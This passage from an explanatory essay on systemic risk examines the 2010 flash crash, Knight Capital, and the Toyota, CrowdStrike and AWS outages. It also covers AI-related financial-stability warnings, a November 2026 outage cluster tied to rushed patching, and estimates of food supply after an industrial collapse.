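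### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the program's large sell order and the nervous market it sold into. In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had been "spoofing", which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-minis that day, and he admitted that they contributed to an extreme imbalance. He cancelled them at 14:40, just before the steepest fall.

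Aldrich and colleagues examined the full record of orders and found little or no relationship between offers as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they find the regulators' first explanation consistent with the data. If he did contribute, the crash would partly be a case of misuse. But he aimed to profit from small, temporary price swings, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash.

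In an early version of their study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) concluded that the high-frequency traders had made the fall worse. The published version emphasises that the traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. These findings can both be true, because a program that sells whenever it holds too much does little damage on a quiet day but deepens a fall when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further.

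Another explanation is that the links between exchanges failed. Traders normally keep prices aligned across exchanges by buying a share where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld which found that this activity broke down just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. Each seller then had to rely on the buyers in one marketplace. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at depressed prices, so it was harmed by a crash it may have helped cause.

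Investigators could not rerun the day or inspect the programs that were trading, so nobody can settle the cause by experiment. The evidence still supports a failure of interaction, because each leading explanation requires a shortage of willing buyers as well as a trigger, and no investigator has found a broken program that would account for the whole event.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

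On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its own software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges missed one of them. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal that activated the new code also activated the old program.

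The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped when the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and had not retested the program, so it kept sending orders after that point. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

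Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too.

The two events differ in what would have prevented them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. An equally careful check of every program trading on 6 May 2010 might have found no faults, because the fund's program followed its rule and the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small, as their owners intended. A price limit in the fund's program might have helped, but the market would still have been short of buyers when the next large seller arrived.

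Knight's failure moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10 per cent, and some investors paid too much or received too little. It did not set off a general crash, even though it involved more than the $1.9 billion that the fund had sold before the pause in 2010. One likely reason is that Knight's program bought about as much as it sold and spread its trades over 154 shares. The damage depended more on whether other traders' reactions added to the error than on the error's size.

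### When a price fall feeds itself

Many investors tell their software to sell if a price falls to a certain level, either to limit losses or because a lender requires it. Suppose that each 1 per cent fall in the market triggers automatic sales worth *S*, and that sales worth *D* are enough to push the price down by another 1 per cent. *D* measures the depth of the market, meaning how much buyers will take without demanding a much lower price. An initial fall *f* then causes a second fall of *f* × *S*/*D*, which causes a third, and so on. If *S* is smaller than *D*, the falls shrink and add up to

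$$\text{total fall} = \frac{f}{1 - S/D}$$

If *S* is larger than *D*, each fall is bigger than the one before, and the price keeps dropping until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. The table uses invented figures for depth to show what happens after an initial fall of 1 per cent when *S* is £40 million.

| Market depth, *D* | *S*/*D* | Total fall after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
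|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 0.4 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| £50 million | 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5% |
| £32 million | 1.25 | 8.2% | 33% | No limit in the formula |

The sellers behave identically in all three rows, and only the number of willing buyers changes. A regulator who inspected the selling programs therefore couldn't tell a safe market from a dangerous one.

In a real market, depth also changes during the fall. On 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 E-minis. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Once the middlemen had bought as much as they were willing to hold, *D* shrank, and a fall that might otherwise have faded began to grow.

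Market depth can also stay very low for days. During the turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025, the number of E-mini orders waiting near the market price fell by about 90 per cent, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. With so few orders waiting, a sale that would normally go unnoticed could move prices a long way.

Borrowing increases *S*. Suppose that an investor owns £100 million of shares and has to keep debt at or below a fraction *d* of their value. If the investor is already at the limit and prices fall, the investor has to sell shares to repay part of the loan:

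$$\text{forced sale} = \text{loss} \times \frac{d}{1-d}$$

A 1 per cent fall costs the investor £1 million. The investor must then sell £1 million of shares if the debt is half their value, but £4 million if it is four-fifths. More borrowing can therefore move a market from the first row of the table to the last without any change in the software.

### What a circuit breaker can stop

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. The one that paused E-mini trading in 2010 checks whether a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price outside a permitted range, which was then six index points, or about half a per cent. If so, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, which lasted five seconds in 2010. An auction then sets a new starting price. In the example, the pause prevents the next round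 of selling and gives *D* time to recover.

Pausing E-mini trading for five seconds does unusually little harm for a shutdown, because almost nobody needs to buy a contract in that time. Disconnecting a power grid, by contrast, cuts off hospitals. The pause was also automatic, so it worked faster than any human supervisor could have.

Trading halts have several weaknesses. The 2010 pause covered only one market, and some of the most extreme prices, including Accenture's one cent, came after it, when individual shares were still short of buyers. US regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares. A halt also gives buyers little reason to return if bad news justifies the fall, and it does not cancel the debts that force people to sell. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. A halt triggered by market-wide price moves can also miss a fault like Knight's. Catching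 that fault required a limit inside the firm, but Knight had not connected its limits to the system that sent the orders.

The pause may also have contributed less to the 2010 recovery than it is credited with. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the pause, so the two effects are hard to separate. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this finding preliminary, but if it is right, a halt that did not also restore reliable information might have achieved less.

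### Official warnings about AI

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Central banks now study what could happen as AI makes more financial decisions. The main British assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, also titled *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concentrated on the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions and in trading, reliance on the companies that supply it, and cyberattacks.

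Many trading firms could use similar models and so make similar trades, which could make a fall in prices larger. Suppose that 40 firms each plan to sell £10 million of shares if prices fall far enough. If their trigger points are spread evenly over falls of 1 to 10 per cent, each 1 per cent fall triggers £40 million of sales. In a market with a depth of £100 million, an initial fall of 1 per cent would end at 1.7 per cent, as in the first row of the table. But if all the firms rely on the same model and so sell at 1 per cent, the same initial fall triggers £400 million of sales and ends at 5 per cent. Each firm plans to sell no more than before, but the fall is larger because they all sell at once, most of them sooner than they otherwise would have. The trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated made shared mistakes for a similar reason.

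British officials are trying to measure this effect. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study AI risks, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests will focus on "herding". The committee had accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

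Dependence on a few suppliers is a different problem, because an outage or flaw at one supplier could affect many banks even if their models produced entirely different outputs. A trading halt would not repair such a common-cause failure.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) concluded that rapid advances in the most capable AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. The following month Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system. He warned that such AI may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could undermine confidence across whole markets (FSB, 2026). He also wrote that "the risks associated with frontier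 AI will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of new models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack. The letter also connected AI to borrowing. Investors have been using more borrowed money in bond and share markets while prices are high and optimism about AI is strong, which could make a future fall worse (FSB, 2026). In the example above, this means a larger *S*. This can happen even if no AI system trades, because it depends only on investors borrowing to bet on AI.

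A cyberattack is misuse rather than diffuse risk, but it can start a feedback loop that nobody planned. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to send a false report of explosions at the White House, and a flash crash followed. Officials' warnings about interaction effects are good evidence that they take these effects seriously. But the warnings concern financial stability, and a financial crisis could be severe without threatening human survival.

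### How the Bank of England tests for interaction

An ordinary stress test that asks whether one bank would survive a given shock can miss the danger that firms' individually sensible responses will together make the shock worse. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched an exercise to look for this danger. It describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024).

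The Bank of England first gathered information and then sent the firms a hypothetical scenario in which rising geopolitical tension causes ten days of sharp movements in interest rates and asset prices. In the scenario, according to the Bank's *Detail on the system-wide exploratory scenario hypothetical scenario* (2023), the financial sector amplifies the shock and firms begin to doubt whether others can pay them. The Bank wanted to learn what each firm would do and why, and whether their combined reactions would deepen the crisis.

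The method can find problems that no single firm can see. Suppose ten funds each plan to survive a crisis by borrowing £1 billion from the same bank, which would lend no more than £4 billion in total. Each firm's plan looks sound on its own, but adding up the plans shows that six of the funds would have to sell assets instead. The real exercise found a similar problem. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* reports that the market proved considerably resilient, but that firms other than banks overestimated how much cash they could obtain, which could have amplified the shock in slightly different conditions.

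The same approach could work outside finance. If a grid operator had asked every data centre in northern Virginia what its equipment would do after three dips in voltage, it would have learned that much of the demand for power could disappear at once. The Bank is repeating the exercise for private markets, where companies raise money without selling shares or bonds to the public, and published the scenario in June 2026.

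The exercise relies on firms predicting their own behaviour over days, which limits what it can reveal about events like the flash crash. Managers cannot reliably predict what their software will do in the next second, particularly if it learns. A comparable test for AI would have to run the firms' actual programs together in a simulated market, with the suppliers and data feeds they share in reality. Firms may hesitate to hand over valuable software, but without it a regulator could test only what managers believe about their programs.

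### Effects on food, power and production

After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer cannot be reversed this way. People can also manage without a stock market for some time. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, at the start of the First World War, while American farms, railways and factories kept operating.

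A longer failure of banking could do much more harm. Farmers borrow to buy seed and fuel months before they can sell a harvest, importers need credit to pay for shipments, and power companies need it to buy gas. If lending stopped for a season, less food would grow and fewer ships would sail, even though the land and ships were intact. People can also go hungry when there is enough food if they lose their wages or cannot access their money. The poorest countries would probably suffer most, because they have less to spend on imports when credit disappears.

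These effects take weeks or months, which gives governments time to lend directly, ration food or order companies to keep delivering. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that the British financial system had kept supporting the wider economy despite the effects of conflict in the Middle East, though that was a much milder test than a worldwide banking failure. A market failure alone is therefore unlikely to cause collapse.

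The danger is greater if the financial failure coincides with physical damage. Repair crews need wages, spare parts and fuel, and a country that cannot pay foreign suppliers will wait longer for new transformers. In the repair-backlog example, a banking crisis would slow repairs just as the backlog was growing. Emergency measures also need officials who can communicate and records they can trust. If an attack or a shared software flaw corrupted both banks' accounts and their backups, a government could still order shops to release food, but it would not know who owned or owed what.

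## Records of failures in factories and shared software

On 29 August 2023, Toyota stopped all 14 of its assembly plants in Japan, which make about a third of its cars, because some servers had run out of disk space. Nothing in the plants had broken, but Toyota keeps small stocks of parts and orders more as it needs them, so the assembly lines could not run after the servers that process those orders failed.

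Toyota explained the failure in a statement on 6 September. Two days before the halt, staff doing routine maintenance had deleted and reorganised data that had built up in a database. The disk ran out of space during this work, and the system stopped. The backup servers ran on the same system and failed in the same way, so Toyota could not switch to them. Engineers moved the data to a larger server on 29 August, and the plants reopened the next day.

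This was a common-cause failure and not a cascade like the one in Ohio in 2003, because the main servers did not bring down the backups.

Reliability engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much a backup is worth. Suppose that each of two servers has a chance *q* of failing when the company needs it, and that a share β of those failures have a cause that would stop both. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

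The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. If *q* is 1 per cent and the servers share no weakness, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about one time in 925. With a third identical server, all three still fail about one time in 1,000, because the shared cause would stop that server too.

### One file on 8.5 million computers

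On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike published its analysis the following month. The file contained rules for recognising suspicious activity. Each rule could test 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program had never needed to read it. When a new rule required a particular value there, the program tried to read past the end of its list, and because it ran at the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The software that checked new files had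 approved this one because it was written to assume that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent files like this one to everyone at once.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been off or offline. Many of the others crashed whenever they started, so they could not download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again.

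At 15 minutes each, the 8.5 million repairs would keep 1,000 technicians busy for about a year. Recovery took only days because thousands of organisations had their own technicians. Repair capacity therefore grew with the damage, which is what removed the threshold in the repair-backlog example. The technicians also had electricity and working telephones. A flaw that also stopped power stations would have left them without either.

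### Amazon's missing address

The third case began with programs that undid each other's work. Amazon Web Services rents computing power and storage to other companies. A customer's software finds one of its services by looking up the service's name in a kind of internet address book, and Amazon updates those entries automatically. One program lists the servers that should receive requests. Three copies of another program apply these lists, working independently so that the system can keep working if one fails.

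According to Amazon's own summary, the entry for DynamoDB, a widely used database service in its northern Virginia region, disappeared late on 19 October 2025:

1. One copy of the program checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly.
2. A second copy applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
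4. The second copy deleted that old list, which left the entry with no servers at all.
5. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could correct, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Customers could not connect to the database for almost three hours. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks all had problems, although none could have passed the failure to another, so for them it was a common-cause failure. The failure also cascaded inside Amazon. The system that starts new virtual servers used the database to keep track of its physical machines, and it lost track of many of them during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to re-establish contact with so many machines at once that attempts expired before it could complete them. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Amazon could not launch new servers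 normally until about 14 hours after the first fault.

The second failure is relevant to the claim about networks because a queue of unfinished work kept the system down after the original cause had gone, even though no program was trying to do so. The queue would have taken longer to clear without people who understood it.

### Why companies share suppliers anyway

Suppose 100 hospitals each use different software, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, one hospital fails each year, and the other 99 can take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same program, with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a year, but all 100 fail on the same day, on average once a century.

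A large supplier may also make better software than a hundred small ones. If the shared program failed only once in 500 years, patients would be better off on average, and each hospital would be right to choose it. But on the day it failed, no hospital could help another, and the collapse pathway depends on that worst day. This is a simple example of a diffuse risk, because the danger comes from every hospital making the same good choice.

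Using several suppliers also has drawbacks, because staff have to learn more systems and each supplier has fewer people to look for flaws. An easier precaution is to keep one supplier but send updates to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of computers and waited an hour, the file would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

### Six days in November 2026

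Between 12 and 17 November 2026, enough well-known services failed in the United States that many people suspected the failures were linked. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the available explanations for nine incidents, including outages at the AI company Anthropic and the hotel chain Marriott. The other seven are in the table.

| Organisation | Date | What stopped | Stated cause | Reported link to security patches |
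|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | Outlook email for about a business day, then other services too | Three errors | None |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Departures nationwide, for more than four hours | A new router that flooded the network | None |
| Workday, which runs payroll and staff records | 13 November | Payroll and timekeeping | Services at a backup site wrote to live databases | None |
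| United Airlines | 16 November | Departures, for 60 to 90 minutes | No underlying cause given | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Payments and account balances, for a couple of hours | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Disputed |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Its classified internal network, for about three days | Patches to a programming language | Yes |
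| Apple | 17 November | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update | Not stated |

Investigators have since learned most about the halt to flights. It began with a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, while the FAA was replacing old copper wires with fibre. According to Hochstein, the network that carries air traffic data filled up with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That would be a light load for modern equipment, but *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) reports that it overwhelmed slower, older systems across the country.

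On 1 December the contractor said that the routers were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages, according to Associated Press' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). The FAA blames a faulty installation, as Associated Press' *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say* (2026) reports. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the router was misconfigured, the fibre line was flawed, and the flood exposed a dormant weakness in the network, according to Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026). The accounts differ on who or what was to blame, but in all of them one device started the failure, which spread through a weakness that old equipment had in common. The event therefore combined a cascade with a shared flaw.

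Stopping departures works rather like a trading halt, because controllers can land the aircraft already in the air while no new ones take off. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said more than 4,000 planes had landed without an incident. The delays lasted much longer than the fault. Two days later, airlines cancelled nearly 2,300 flights and delayed 18,689, according to ABC News figures in Slashdot's *FAA Router In Middle-of-nowhere Arkansas Identified as Cause of Nationwide Flight Chaos* (2026).

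The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications. In October it recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. Its own network then failed during patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Even after the network was working again, managers staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the heaviest load on it. Amazon's engineers had limited incoming work for a similar reason.

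Several of these failures involved safeguards, as one would expect from Perrow's theory. The NSA was closing security holes, and CrowdStrike's file was a security measure. Workday's trouble reportedly began with a test of its emergency backup site.

### Whether the outages were an attack

A sudden flood of messages looks like an attack, so the suspicion was reasonable. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mullin told reporters he was 98 per cent certain the suspicion was wrong. Gooding reports that on 18 November Clayton told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the same hearing and mentions patching as well as routine maintenance.

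Officials have a motive to reassure people, so the technical explanations are better evidence than the denials of an attack. A contractor has described how its own equipment caused the FAA's failure, which is embarrassing to admit. Workday and Apple also blamed their own operations. The cause of United's failure remains unclear, but nobody has produced evidence of an attacker in any of the seven cases.

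The damage from a network failure rarely shows whether an attack or an accident caused it. In March 2022, a cyberattack on a parts supplier stopped 14 Toyota plants for a day, and full disks had much the same effect on the same plants in 2023. But attackers can strike again. According to *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), hackers attacked supermarket refrigerators across Europe in 2026 and spoiled food worth millions of dollars. Those hackers can choose new targets after the shops repair their equipment, whereas a misconfigured router does no more harm once engineers disconnect it.

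### How likely such a cluster is by chance

Random events come in clusters more often than most people expect. Suppose that outages large enough for national news occur independently of one another, at an average of *m* a week. The chance of seven or more in a given week is

$$P(N \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

The sum is the chance of six or fewer outages. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that seven outages fall within some seven-day period during a year, starting on any day.

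| Average number a week, *m* | Chance of seven or more in a given week | Chance of such a stretch within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1 in 12,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 220 | 59% |
| 3 | 1 in 30 | 99% |

The week of outages in November is hard to explain by chance if the usual number is one a week, but if it is two, a week like that should occur in most years. The usual number is uncertain. Whittaker (2026), who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that he does not know whether outages have become more frequent.

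He argues that a big outage makes people more alert, so journalists report smaller ones they would otherwise have ignored. Microsoft had a longer outage in September that received much less attention. United's problem lasted about an hour and resembled several others at airlines over the past year or so. If heightened attention raised the number of reported outages from one a week to two, the chance of such a cluster would rise from 2 per cent to 59 per cent, even though no more computers had failed.

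A shared pressure could have the same effect. If it led to hurried repairs that doubled the real number of outages, the result in the table would be the same. We can't tell from the cluster alone which explanation is right. Nor can we conclude that the outages were connected, because a higher rate produces more clusters even when every failure is independent.

The count is also less reliable than it looks, because people noticed the cluster before deciding which outages belonged to it. Some of the outages may not be separate events. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble in the same week as JPMorgan, whose problem delayed transactions at other large banks. If JPMorgan's problem caused some of the trouble at the other two, counting each bank separately would make the cluster look less likely than it was.

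Timing is a better clue, because when a shared component fails, its users usually fail almost together, as CrowdStrike's customers did within 78 minutes. The November outages were spread over six days and their stated causes involve different equipment, so a single fault can't explain them all unless several of the stated causes are wrong. A common pressure could still have contributed, and would appear as a higher rate of failure over weeks or months.

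To detect such a pressure, an investigator could record the hours of downtime at the same few hundred organisations before and after the number of patches rose. This would remove the effect of news coverage. The investigator could also compare organisations that installed many patches with similar ones that installed few. A patch shortly before an outage is weak evidence by itself. A bank that installs patches on nine days out of ten will have about nine-tenths of its outages on those days, even if the patches are harmless.

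### The dispute over rushed repairs

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and companies want to patch the flaws before attackers use them. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that these patches contributed to the outages at the NSA and banks. Tangermann quotes a congressional official from that report as saying, "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once". *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also connected the outages with badly installed patches.

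Others thought this went beyond the evidence. Hochstein found explicit reports that patching was involved only in the NSA's case. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) notes that the Washington Sun relied on three anonymous sources. It rates the Sun's report misleading and the idea of a new systemic risk from AI-driven patching unproven, because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations.

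This objection is convincing for the FAA, since a router replacement has nothing to do with flaws found by AI. It is weaker for the NSA. The agency's statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but patching is a form of maintenance, and Clayton named PHP. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported the same explanation from several other sources. JPMorgan blamed a bug without saying how it got there, so its statement fits either view.

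On 24 November, six days after Hochstein and Crosscheck wrote, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent banking outages to real-time patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This is stronger evidence than anonymous sources, because Moynihan runs one of the affected banks. It is also a flattering explanation, since it presents an outage as a result of taking security seriously. But the bank had clearly been under pressure. In October it disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, according to Forlini.

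Patching therefore explains the NSA outage and probably some of the trouble at the banks, but not the halt to flights or, by the company's account, Workday's failure. AI's role is less certain than patching's. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that on the second day of the NSA's disruption, it was still unknown whether a person or an AI had found the PHP flaws. All of this is compatible with the official view that the outages were separate, since hurry can lead two banks to make separate mistakes.

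Whittaker suggests a different shared pressure that fits the FAA better. Airlines and other essential industries have put off replacing old systems for decades and have lost many of the people who knew how those systems worked. Mullin similarly described "new technology" placed on top of very old computers. On this view, flaws found by AI are one of several reasons to change fragile systems, and a planned upgrade can do as much damage as an urgent patch.

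### When repairs cause outages

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that an AI can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. He said the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff do not always have time to test updates fully.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in 2,000 causes an outage. The bank has an outage about every ten months. If it installs 1,000 patches a month instead, and shorter tests double the risk of each one, it has an outage about once a month on average. If two banks both make this change, and their outages are independent and last as long as before, the total time when both are down at once increases a hundredfold, even though no flaw has passed between them.

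Each bank still has good reason to patch quickly, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is fixed. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. Regulators could reduce the danger of overlapping outages without slowing the most urgent work, for instance by asking banks that depend on one another not to install risky updates on the same night.

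Steinhauer expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. That is plausible as long as repairs remove more flaws than they add. If one patch in ten introduced a new flaw, fixing 1,000 flaws would lead to about 111 more repairs, but the work would never end if each patch introduced one new flaw on average. Companies also keep writing new software, so the number of flaws will keep falling only if they remove flaws faster than they add them.

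## Estimates of whether people would survive and recover

Most of the blackouts and outages described so far ended within days. A network failure would cause permanent collapse only if it reached most of the world, outlasted stored food and fuel, continued despite attempts at repair, killed a large share of the population and left the survivors unable to rebuild. Evidence that a failure could meet one of these conditions is only weak evidence that it could meet the next.

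### How the conditions combine

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of five probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fail across most of the world at some point this century | 10% | 10% |
| The failure outlasts stored food and fuel | 20% | 2% |
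| People cannot restore essential services for years | 25% | 0.5% |
| Most people die | 50% | 0.25% |
| The survivors never recover | 10% | 0.025% |

The result is one in 4,000. Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the result, but people know far less about some of them than about others. If the last number were 1 per cent, the result would be one in 40,000, and if it were 50 per cent, the result would be one in 800.

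Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results can badly understate the chance that all five hold, because the conditions may be related. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance overall. If there is a one-in-four chance that the world has hidden weaknesses, which raise the chance of every condition to 65 per cent, and a three-in-four chance that it is sturdy, which lowers it to 5 per cent, the average is still 20 per cent. But the chance that all five hold is about 90 times higher than if they were independent.

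| How the conditions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% |
| Partly linked by hidden weaknesses | 2.9% |
| Always occur together | 20% |

Real safeguards share weaknesses. Working telephones, for example, help operators limit a blackout, crews repair the damage and officials distribute food. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of safeguards therefore matters less than what they all depend on. But one failure can also make another less likely. If many people died early, each survivor would have more stored food.

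Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that preventing disasters can make the last condition look worse. If ten disasters were equally likely and people could recover from nine of them, the chance of no recovery after a disaster would be one in ten. Preventing five of the recoverable disasters would raise that chance to one in five, even though the world would be safer.

### Growing food without industry

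Much of the research on a worldwide loss of electricity comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017. He co-authored most of the studies below, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far harvests would fall. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and used a statistical model to relate each cell's yield to its climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, nitrogen and pesticides:

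$$\ln(\text{expected yield}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

Each *x* is one of these factors, and each β measures that factor's effect. Because the model uses a logarithm, losing an input cuts the yield by the same percentage whatever the other inputs are. Going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to none cuts wheat yields by 45 per cent, and doing the same with pesticides cuts them by 39 per cent. Losing both leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third of the yield.

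The researchers then changed the inputs to match what farmers would have after the grid failed. In the first year, stored diesel keeps farm machinery running, but electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. From the second year they have no machinery, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on draft animals and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
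|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses reach 75 per cent in some heavily industrialised farming regions, such as parts of central Europe. They are smallest in Africa, averaging about 26 per cent.

Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger than their model predicts, because they had no worldwide data on seeds or farmers' skills. Most maize, for example, grows from hybrid seed that specialised companies produce. The model predicts that rice yields would rise without pesticides, which probably reflects poor data. It also assumes that enough transport survives to carry supplies to farms and food away from them.

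In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed a larger fall of 60 per cent, estimated from nineteenth-century harvests in Japan and the United States. They calculated that farms could still meet 115 per cent of human needs if people halved food waste and stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel. If their other assumptions held, farms could meet about 150 per cent of needs after the 48 per cent fall in the table.

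Food would not be where people need it, however. Cole and colleagues estimated the stocks and later harvests of each continent:

| Continent | Months of stored food | Later supply per person, in kilocalories a day |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 |
| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 |
| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 |
| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 |

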